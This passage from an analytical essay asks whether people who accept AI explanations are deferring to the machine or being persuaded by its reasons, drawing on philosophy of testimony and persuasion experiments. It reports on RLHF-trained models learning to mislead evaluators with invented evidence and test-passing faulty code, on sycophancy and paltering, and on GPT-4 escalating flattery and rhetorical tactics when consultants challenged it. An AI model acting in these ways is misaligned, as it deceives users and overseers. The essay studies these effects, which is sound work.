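These experiments show that some readers notice some flaws, but not how many readers are careful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, contradictions cut agreement with wrong answers from 83.3% to 69.7%, a fall of about one-sixth. If the questions were otherwise alike, the same average fall could occur if one reader in six checked everything and the rest checked nothing, or if every reader checked and had a one-in-six chance of noticing the contradiction.

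A false argument with no visible flaw doesn't provide even this evidence. If the paragraph describes the harmless mole accurately, a careless reader who notices only the medical terms will believe the diagnosis, and so will a careful reader who checks the description against their arm, which is all the reasoning a layperson could be expected to do.

Expert checking does not always help either. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the headline study, also describes trivia statements given to 610 people. The researchers had each checked the explanations independently, after instruction from a professional fact-checker. Yet one printed example classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The explanation labelled honest describes matte black paint, and the one labelled deceptive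 says the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange. The mistake may affect only the printed example, but people who were looking for false explanations missed it.

An accepted answer is therefore informative only if the explanation had a flaw that the person could have found. Someone who accepted the claim about Brazil with both population figures in front of them probably did not weigh the argument. Accepting a well-made explanation doesn't indicate whether the person read it closely.

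## Asking whether the reader trusted the source or was convinced by the reasons

Suppose a friend tells someone that 391 is not a prime number. If the person believes it because the friend is good at arithmetic, the belief is only as reliable as the friend's arithmetic. But if the friend adds that 391 is 17 times 23, the person can do the multiplication, and then it no longer matters whether the friend is good at arithmetic or even honest.

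The friend's first remark is testimony, which means telling someone something and expecting them to take the speaker's word for it. The second is an argument. A belief based on testimony depends on the speaker's reliability, but a hearer who sees that an argument's reasons hold can accept its conclusion whether or not the speaker is reliable.

Whether readers trusted the source or were convinced by the reasons is a separate question from how carefully they read. A patient, for example, can research a surgeon thoroughly and then take the surgeon's diagnosis entirely on trust.

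### Taking someone's word

*Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. Someone who is convinced by a liar's proof believes the statement but not the speaker. On Moran's "assurance view", a speaker who tells us something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives us a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. For example, a man who says he is embarrassed vouches for it, while his blush is only evidence of it.

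Philosophers disagree about whether hearers need positive reasons to trust a speaker. Reductionists say hearers do, because they think testimony justifies a belief only with support from other sources, such as having observed that similar speakers are usually right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, anti-reductionists hold that testimony is itself a source of warrant (roughly, justification). On this view, hearers may believe what they are told unless they have grounds for doubt.

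The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* gives arguments for and against the view that hearers need a reason to trust a speaker. One argument for it is that speakers can deceive, so a hearer who trusts them without a reason seems gullible. Against it, nobody has personally checked enough testimony to establish that it is generally reliable, and young children learn from testimony long before they can assess anyone's record.

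Elizabeth Fricker, who is closer to the reductionists, argues that hearers should monitor each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Jennifer Lackey combines the two positions, arguing that hearers need some positive reasons and that the speaker's statement must also be reliable. In one of her examples, a man finds a book that an alien has dropped. It looks like a diary in English, and he reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the aliens. He has no particular reason to doubt this, but he also has no idea whether aliens write the truth in diaries or use English words as we do, so it seems irrational for him to believe it.

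A new chatbot user has more evidence than the man with the diary, because they have probably heard that such systems are often right. But they may not know which kinds of question the systems get wrong. Fricker's advice is also hard to follow here, since a language model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one, without the hesitation that might give a person away.

### Whether an AI system can testify

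Many philosophers treat a machine's output as an instrument reading. Fricker denies that thermometers and fuel gauges testify, and Lackey restricts testimony to persons. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) quotes Sanford Goldberg's argument that relying on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds for it, such as its track record or its manufacturer's reputation. If chatbots are instruments, their users need such grounds too, even if anti-reductionists are right that human speakers can be trusted by default.

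But the boundary is hard to defend. Lackey argues that a teacher who rejects evolution can still testify to it in class. Billy Wheeler asks why a machine can't testify too, if testifiers don't have to believe what they say.

Freiman and Miller propose a middle category, "quasi-testimony". A machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony if the designers made it sufficiently similar to testimony and it conforms to a norm like those for human testimony in the same setting. An automated airport announcement qualifies, because passengers rely on it as they would on an employee reading out the same words. It is less clear that a given chatbot answer conforms to any norm of testimony, because developers do not decide a chatbot's sentences in advance, as designers do for airport announcements.

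Freiman (2023) later rejected both existing categories for beliefs people get from conversational AI. The instrument account concerns signs, such as the position of a needle, but a chatbot user responds to what sentences mean. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions, but also find the objections weighty.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can testify, because asserting something means taking on a commitment and nobody can hold a machine to one. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Robert Brandom, a parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not committed itself to the claim. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for the machine.

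The example supports a weaker conclusion. If the squawk is reliable, it is evidence for anyone who knows the parrot's record. Sparrow and Flenady accept that people can form beliefs by observing a machine over time, as long as they take responsibility for them. They also allow that a good observed record may be enough to vouch for a machine, without a full explanation of how it works. So a system could give someone good evidence about a mole without testifying to anything.

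Work from 2026 continues the dispute. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Its training text includes people telling each other things, but the model does not take responsibility for what it tells a user. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

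*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) starts from how people treat AI outputs. We check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but with an informant we also ask whether they are sincere and in a position to know. This is the most useful approach for classifying an accepted answer. One user may accept a diagnosis of melanoma on the system's word, and another may treat it like a thermometer reading. Both depend on the system's reliability, unlike a user who was convinced by the reasons. The first user may also think someone has vouched for the diagnosis when nobody has.

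### Removing the source, then the reasons

A two-part test can show what a reader's belief depends on. The first part presents the same text as the work of an unknown author. The second presents only the verdict, without the reasons, under the system's name. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Without the source | Without the reasons | What the belief depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Belief survives | Belief disappears | The text |
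| Belief disappears | Belief survives | Trust in the system |
| Belief survives | Belief survives | Either one was enough, or the reader already agreed |
| Belief disappears | Belief disappears | Both together |

The first row has "the text" rather than "the reasons" because removing the author's name still leaves the fluent prose and medical terms. Researchers therefore still need the argument-quality test.

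Researchers can run the test on separate groups. A single reader has already read the explanation, so they can only imagine whether they would have believed the paragraph about the mole in an unsigned leaflet, or the answer "melanoma" without an explanation. They may guess wrong, especially if they want to think of themselves as hard to fool.

Hiding the author's name may not stop readers from guessing the source, either. In one experiment, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*) did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or a language model. Of those advised by a language model, 94% correctly identified it as an AI. Of those advised by a person, 53% thought the adviser was an AI, and persuasion rates did not differ detectably between participants who held different beliefs about the adviser (51% and 47%).

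### Premises that the reader takes on trust

The argument that a mole is melanoma has at least three steps: its border is irregular, irregular borders are a warning sign, and the signs together make melanoma likely. A layperson can look at the border but may not know how uneven it has to be to count as irregular. They can't tell from looking at the mole that irregular borders are a warning sign, and judging whether the signs together make melanoma likely takes experience with many moles. So they may draw the conclusion themselves and still take every premise on trust.

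This person's belief may disappear in both parts of the test. The word "melanoma" alone would not have convinced them, and they might not have believed the claims about borders if they had read them in an unsigned leaflet. The reasons persuaded them, but only because they trusted the source.

A reader may also trust different sources for different premises. Someone who learned the warning signs from a doctor relies on the doctor for those signs and on the AI system only for what it reported about the photograph. Asking "How do I know this?" about each premise shows which ones depend on the system.

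People can also take a premise on trust even when they could check it. One question Jones and colleagues used was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. When arguing for the true answer, the language model several times gave Mount Everest a height of about 0.15 mm on a 57 mm ball, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. A reader could find the mistake by scaling down the mountain's real height, but one who accepted the figure took part of the argument on trust.

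### Whether acceptance follows the system's record

If people accept answers because they trust a system, they should accept fewer after learning it has often been wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this with questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions and then received advice on five of them. For the first four, a "helpful" assistant always supported the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always supported the wrong one.

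The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Both assistants now supported the wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant, and others saw only a message with its answer. Half the students also learned the right answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth.

| Form of advice | Told right answers? | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
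|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Answer only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answers responded strongly to the assistant's record. For students without that feedback, the record made no reliable difference with either form of advice, but they may not have known about the errors. Both assistants agreed with each student's first answer on two of the four earlier questions and disagreed on the other two, so these students could not identify the unhelpful assistant by counting disagreements and had to judge what it told them.

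Comparing conversations with bare answers approximates the second part of the removal test. Overall, 42% of students switched after a conversation and 17% after seeing only an answer, so trust in the source alone probably accounts for less than half of the switching. But conversations add other things besides reasons, such as flattery, which was associated with successful persuasion. The researchers also described the source differently, calling the bare message a hint from "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversational assistant an advisor.

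Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. In their fourth experiment, the language model won people over on 83% of the first questions where it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. But this high initial rate may be due more to the model's text than to trust. Among students who received feedback in the third experiment, bare answers won them over on only about 30% of these questions, compared with 61% to 74% for conversations.

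In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its answer to a fifth question they were unsure about. An estimated 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance. Some students therefore seem to have been convinced by an assistant they did not trust, which is hard to explain as deference.

### Checking the source and checking the content

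Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" in 2010 for the ways people guard against misinformation from others. They distinguish vigilance towards the source, which concerns whether a speaker is competent and honest, from vigilance towards the content, which concerns whether a claim fits what the hearer already believes. When a claim seems absurd, the hearer has reason to doubt the speaker, but also has reason to reconsider the claim if the speaker is reliable.

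Jones and colleagues found that students were somewhat vigilant about the content of the assistant's arguments. On the first question of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it changed students' minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But resisting false claims did not make students more wary of the assistant. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 90% of students on the last question and the unhelpful one persuaded 89%.

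The researchers suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The students' caution was partly justified, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence in the initial surveys were wrong. A disagreement was therefore weak evidence that the assistant was unreliable. Similarly, a person who rejects a chatbot's claim about their own mole may keep trusting it about other people's.

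Students who discovered the assistant was unreliable couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, they thought it was about equally likely to be mistaken or under instructions to mislead (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. A user who treats a chatbot as an informant needs to know which it is, because an honest but mistaken adviser may be safe to trust on other subjects.

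### Whether trust in AI predicts acceptance

Another test is whether people who trust AI more are more likely to change their minds. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about two moral dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the other, saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge. Each participant then read aloud a ChatGPT argument against their own judgment and judged the case again.

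About a third of participants reversed their judgment (32% for the switch dilemma and 37% for the footbridge). General trust in AI did not predict reversal. In both dilemmas, participants who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse, and low confidence in the first judgment also predicted reversal in the switch dilemma. Tamura and colleagues infer that participants evaluated the argument instead of following their general attitude to AI. They also mention that people may look for an obvious flaw and, if they find none, accept an argument that seems good enough.

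The study can't show how much the arguments mattered, because every participant received one. It had no comparison group that saw only the AI's verdict or reconsidered without seeing either. People who are unsure may change their answers when asked again, which could also explain why difficulty and low confidence predicted reversal. The study also didn't compare AI arguments with human ones, and participants rated their trust in AI after the task.

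The trust questions may also have been too general. One item was "AI generally produces correct results", but a moral dilemma has no agreed correct result, and someone can trust AI with facts but not with ethics. Trust did predict following wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where the problems had definite solutions. In Danry and colleagues' study of headlines, it predicted moving towards a label alone, but not the extra effect of adding an explanation. Trust may matter most when people have little else to base a judgement on, but none of these studies tested that directly.

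### When trusting the system is reasonable

Trust that matches a system's record is not overtrust, even when it leads someone to accept a wrong answer. But the relevant record is often how reliable a particular kind of answer is, rather than the system's overall accuracy. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90% of melanomas and 90% of harmless moles, and that 10 of every 1,000 moles people photograph are melanomas. It will label 9 melanomas and 99 harmless moles as melanoma, so only about one in twelve of those verdicts is right. It will label 892 moles harmless and be right about 891 of them. So a user has strong grounds to believe "harmless" and weak grounds to believe "melanoma", although a one-in-twelve chance of cancer is still a good reason to see a doctor.

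An AI system needs to be accurate, but users also need to be able to tell when to rely on it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be accurate and have some detectable feature that lets others judge whether to rely on them. For an AI system, that feature could be a stated confidence that matches how often it is right.

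*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) considers cases where nobody can check whether an answer is right. It proposes testing whether a recommendation stays the same however the missing details of the user's situation are filled in. For example, if a chatbot's diagnosis of a mole changes when the user adds that they have had it since childhood, the first diagnosis depended on a detail the user hadn't given. A stable answer may still be wrong, since a system can make the same mistake every time.

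Taking a pharmacist's word about a dose is a shortcut, but few people would call it a bias. Trusting a system enough to skip a search can also be reasonable, though the 1996 definition could still seem to cover it. Skipping the search looks more like bias if contrary evidence is within easy reach, like the old photograph of the mole.

Many chatbot users are like the students without feedback. Someone who has asked a hundred health questions and never found out which answers were right has no track record to rely on, however helpful the answers seemed. They may still have other good grounds for trust, such as published tests of the system on the same kind of question.

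## Judging whether the AI system is persuading

Tests on readers cannot settle whether the AI system is persuading in any sense stricter than changing a reader's mind, because that depends on the sender. The text about the mole might count as persuasion if the system intends to change the person's mind, if someone instructed it to do so, if its training rewarded text that people approve of, or if the text uses persuasive techniques.

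| What might make it persuasion | Where to look | Can a language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | What the system does when its first attempt fails | Disputed |
| Instruction | The operator's instructions to the model | Yes, if someone gives one |
| Training that rewards approval | How the developer trained the model | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Persuasive technique | The text | Yes, in nearly every answer |

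An answer can meet one criterion for persuasion and fail another. For example, a clinic could instruct a chatbot to get users to book its paid scans, and the chatbot might respond with a plain sentence that uses no persuasive technique.

### Whether persuasion requires an intention

Requiring an intention distinguishes persuasion from other things that change beliefs. A thermometer changes what people believe about the weather, but nobody would say it persuades them. An intention to persuade is also a reason for caution, because someone who wants agreement may leave out whatever counts against their view.

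It is hard to decide whether a language model intends anything. If intending a result requires wanting it, many people would deny that a model has intentions. On a less demanding account, a system intends a result if it keeps changing its approach until it gets that result, as a chess program does when its opponent blocks an attack. By that standard, a chatbot that says a mole is melanoma and answers every doubt with a new argument would seem to intend the person to believe the diagnosis. But a model trained on human writing might generate the same replies simply because people usually defend what they have said.

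Researchers do not consistently require persuasion to be intentional. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) defines persuasion as communication intended to shift beliefs, opinions or attitudes, but looks for it in answers from models that nobody had told to persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes beliefs, attitudes or behavior, and does not mention an aim. This second definition is easier to apply, but it covers almost any informative answer.

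Something can also be good at changing minds without intending to. Some orchids resemble female wasps so closely that males try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. The orchid has no intentions, but it evolved that shape because the shape fooled wasps. A model's text may be convincing for a similar reason, if training favoured whatever raters found convincing. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, compares inaccurate claims by persuasive models to "bullshit", a term philosophers use for speech that is indifferent to the truth and, unlike lying, doesn't require an intent to create a false belief.

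A workable criterion for persuasion is whether an AI system's answer is written the way it is because that kind of text wins agreement. A thermometer doesn't meet this criterion, and we can apply it without first settling what a model wants. The system's instructions and training are good evidence. Persuasive techniques in the answer are weaker evidence, since it may contain arguments only because the user asked for reasons.

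The criterion applies to correct answers too. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish harm from the outcome of persuasion from harm from the process, and argue that existing safeguards focus on the outcome. If text shaped to win approval leads someone to a true belief about a mole, the belief doesn't harm them, but they may have lost a chance to judge for themselves.

### Instructions and training

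An instruction is the easiest criterion to check because someone wrote it down, although users seldom see it. Jones and colleagues told their assistants which answer to argue for, so those assistants clearly met the criterion. The dermatology experiment is borderline because the instruction to explain each diagnosis called for building a case but not for convincing anyone.

Training can favour convincing text even if nobody instructs the model to persuade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one, this training may favour answers that only look right.

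Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The researchers tried one reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

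| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, the answers were hardly more accurate. Evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after the training, so they were not putting in less effort. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students wrote.

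Wen and colleagues call this "unintended" sophistry, meaning that the developers did not intend it, which does not settle whether the model did. The researchers also tried a method that examines a model's internal activity and almost perfectly detects flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than guessing on the errors of the RLHF-trained model. That model may have had no hidden aim to detect, or the method may not carry over from one model to the other.

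*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in the original experiment. The original researchers had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the passages at all. Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used general preferences and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other versions, and they accept that optimizing for users' feedback has produced misleading systems in practice.

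The original figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. They are more informative about training in which neither the model nor the reward can check the facts, so the model can only learn to sound right. Similar conditions might arise if raters with no medical training judged explanations of moles. Even then, the result may depend on the model. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but it did not get worse as its reward rose.

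Later work suggests the same. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so models trained on their preferences "default to assertion". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The paragraph about the mole would come close to paltering if it described the ragged border accurately but left out that many harmless moles have one.

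Training for approval can also have the opposite effect, because people like to hear that they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. A system that drops a correct diagnosis when the person objects is not arguing for its own answer. So one has to know what the raters rewarded, not just that the developer used RLHF.

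### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Poungpeth and colleagues measured how often persuasive techniques appear in ordinary answers. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. The researchers told the answering model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it minimal instructions in others. Another model labelled the answers using a list of 40 techniques.

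When the models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 answers still contained at least one persuasion technique. Of the answers, 68.9% appealed to logic and 34.3% used framing, which means presenting a matter in a particular light. Among 372 highly rated human replies to the same posts, 63.4% contained a technique and 22.6% appealed to logic. People used negative emotion and personal testimony more than the models did, and sometimes used time pressure or threats. The models' answers were more emotional when the subject was mental health, and 53.1% of those answers offered encouragement.

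A criterion that almost every answer meets cannot distinguish persuading from informing. Appeals to logic were most common, at 82.0%, in conversations that began with a request for a simple explanation, and it is hard to explain anything without giving reasons. The comparison with people also does not adjust for length, and a long answer has more room for persuasion techniques than a short comment.

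When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing became more common by 18.4 percentage points, and text that encouraged the user to reflect became less common by 17.6 points. Such text appeared in only 3.7% of these answers. Ordinary answers may give many reasons, but they seem to leave the user more room to think than answers written to persuade.

Poungpeth and colleagues associate the models' reliance on logic with the central route to persuasion, and the human replies with the peripheral route. But the routes describe how a reader thinks, and the audit had no real readers because it simulated its users. The researchers also caution that a message containing a persuasion technique is not necessarily persuasive.

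### Which features of a text change minds

Experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade help to identify what moves readers, though they do not show that ordinary answers are persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Information density, the number of checkable claims per conversation, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions and 75% for models with their developers' own training.

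The denser conversations were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded, because telling another model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

Stafford regards these results as good news for human rationality, because evidence moved people more than psychological tricks did. That may be too optimistic, since people can respond to the amount of evidence without judging its quality. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters and found that the AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims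 per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Because the limit changed speed and length as well as the number of claims, this result does not isolate the effect of the claims.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims (0.05), though even a careful reader could hardly check dozens of claims during a chat.

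Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that density may have an effect because each claim adds some weight, or because a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. The number of claims may also be a cue in itself. Attitudes that people form with little thought tend to fade faster, so the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. By then, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. These results don't suggest that people had thought less about the AI's messages, but the evidence is weak because the remaining human effect was indistinguishable from zero.

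Confident wording is another candidate. Liu and colleagues had either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive argue for right or wrong answers in a quiz. People who worked alone got 70.2% right. They got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved them less in both directions, to 78.0% and 62.4%. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which statistically accounted for part of its advantage. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, the AI used fewer such words and still won.

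Some of the quiz takers were evidently judging what they read. Over the ten questions, quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, with no reliable change when it argued for right ones. If they had been following confidence alone, both rates should have changed together.

### When the user objects

A chatbot's response to an objection is better evidence of persuasion than its first answer, because an honest adviser should sometimes reconsider. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied this with Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with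 Rhetorical Tricks* that the whole study included 244 consultants.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first generated more statistics in support of it. If they pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Continued challenges brought a wider mix of tactics, which the researchers sorted into three classical kinds of appeal:

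- Appeals to credibility included displays of careful calculation and apologies that made errors seem minor.
- Appeals to logic included precise figures and comparisons, some of them with weak support.
- Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and using "we" to suggest a partnership.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* adds that the model could overwhelm users with data and analyses they had not requested.

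Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, that the task may have had no correct answer, and that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. The model's age is a reason to repeat the study with newer models. The second objection is more serious, because if the recommendation was reasonable, a good adviser would also support it with more evidence. Defending a position isn't manipulation, but it is harder to excuse a reply that admits an error, calls it minor and keeps a conclusion that depended on it.

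The logs also don't show why the model behaved this way. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". Training for approval could produce such replies, but so could imitating how people defend their work. Listing the model's tactics also doesn't show that they convinced the consultants who gave in.

GPT-4 had escalated its persuasion over repeated challenges, and the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues partly tests whether newer models do the same. Overall, the models used about as much persuasion with simulated users who corrected them or argued with them as with other users. This is some evidence against escalation, but almost every answer already contained a persuasion technique, and the researchers labelled fewer than three answers per conversation on average.

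A better test would use questions with known answers and challenge the model just as firmly when it is right as when it is wrong. If the model changed its answers mainly when they were wrong, its refusal to change one would be a reason to believe it. If it defended right and wrong answers equally, the person with the mole would learn nothing from its refusal to change the diagnosis, however often they questioned it.

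## Reaching a classification when the tests disagree

The tests for cue deference and persuasion can give conflicting results because each removes a different part of the AI's output. An invented experiment, with made-up figures, shows how to combine them. Suppose researchers show five groups of people a photograph of a harmless mole and ask whether it is melanoma. The empty reason is "because the image shows features of melanoma", and the plausible one is a paragraph on asymmetry and border.

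| What people see | Share who answer "melanoma" |
|---|---|
| The photograph only | 20% |
| The AI's answer, "melanoma" | 45% |
| The AI's answer and an empty reason | 55% |
| The AI's answer and a plausible reason | 70% |
| The same answer and plausible reason, without the AI's name | 60% |

### Dividing up the rise

The AI's full output raises acceptance of the wrong answer by 50 percentage points, from 20% to 70%. The bare answer accounts for 25 of these points (45 − 20), the presence of a reason for 10 (55 − 45), and the content of the reason for 15 (70 − 55).

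Persuasion accounts for 25 of the 50 points if any effect of the text counts, 15 if only the effect of the content counts, and all 50 if any message that changes a mind counts. Two researchers could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about how much persuasion there was, so they need to state their definition along with the result.

The 15 points measure the effect of content only if the two reasons match in length and style, so a paragraph should not be compared with a single sentence. The groups also have to be large. With 100 people in each, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the empty reason would run from about −4 to 24 points, which is too wide to show whether the presence of text had any effect.

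None of the figures shows whether people looked for evidence elsewhere, so automation bias remains possible even among those the paragraph convinced.

### Taking away the AI's name

Without the AI's name, acceptance falls from 70% to 60%, so the name adds only 10 points when people can read the paragraph. This seems to conflict with the 25 points that the bare answer added. The unsigned text raises acceptance by 40 points over the photograph alone, from 20% to 60%. The gains from the bare answer and the unsigned text add up to 65 points, which is more than the total rise of 50 points, from 20% to 70%.

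The sum is too large because it counts some people twice. If adding to the output never makes anyone reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted, the figures limit how many people belong in each row below.

| When people would answer "melanoma" | Number per 100 people |
|---|---|
| With the photograph only | 20 |
| With either the AI's bare answer or the unsigned text | 15 to 25 |
| With the AI's bare answer but not the unsigned text | 0 to 10 |
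| With the unsigned text but not the AI's bare answer | 15 to 25 |
| Only with the AI's name and the paragraph together | 0 to 10 |

For the 15 to 25 people who would have accepted either version, the machine or the text alone would have been enough, so it makes no sense to ask which was responsible. The researchers credit these people's acceptance to whichever part they add first. The paragraph therefore gets half the credit if they add it after the AI's answer, while the unsigned text gets four fifths if they add it before the AI's name.

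Which order to use usually depends on the practical decision being made, since neither is inherently correct. A company deciding whether to delete the explanations needs the 25-point difference between 70% and 45%. If it is deciding whether to keep the explanations but drop the AI's name, it needs the 10-point difference between 70% and 60%.

The unsigned version can also prompt deference. It still states a diagnosis, which some people may accept from any source, and readers may guess that an AI wrote it, as nearly all the people advised by a language model did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Showing another group only an unsigned "melanoma" would measure how much the suggestion alone influences people.

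### Keeping the term automation bias

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep the established term, automation bias, and define it as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information." They cite evidence of it in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also applies the term to advice from language models, and treats fluent explanations as making that advice more credible. It draws on a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, who documented automation bias mainly in clinical decision support systems.

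The case for keeping the term "automation bias" is that the mechanism it describes is clearly still at work. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Neither factor concerns the quality of an argument. In the invented case, the term fits the 25 points from the bare answer. It fits the 15 points from content much less well, because a reader who compares the paragraph with the photograph and sees a ragged border may not have discounted anything.

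Bengio and colleagues discuss automation bias under risks to human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk, and manipulation in a separate section under malicious use. They define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments. They acknowledge that the two sections are closely related and that AI can manipulate people without anyone intending it.

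This division is based on where the risk originates rather than what happens in the reader's mind, so the same experiment appears in both sections. In it, 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased AI, and their own opinions moved towards the AI's. One section presents this as a pattern similar to automation bias, and the other as an estimate of how well AI can manipulate people. Manipulation seems the better fit under the definitions in the *Safety Report*, because fewer than 30% of participants noticed the bias and nothing in the description suggests that they discounted contradictory information.

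The separate headings make sense for policy, since stopping a fraudster and helping a careless user require different measures. But an ordinary chatbot that gives a sincere-sounding, one-sided case for a wrong diagnosis fits neither heading well. Nobody has misused it, and the reader may have weighed everything they could judge.

### Calling it persuasion

Management researchers who study AI explanations often describe their effect as persuasion. Lane and colleagues link evaluators' agreement with the AI to the persuasiveness of its narratives, and MIT Sloan quotes a researcher who studied consultants using GPT-4 as describing a "persuasive counter-response" to their challenges. The term draws attention to the system's reasons, which an alarm could not give. Calling the whole effect automation bias would make it easy to overlook that, in the invented case, half of the rise would disappear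 if the system stopped giving reasons.

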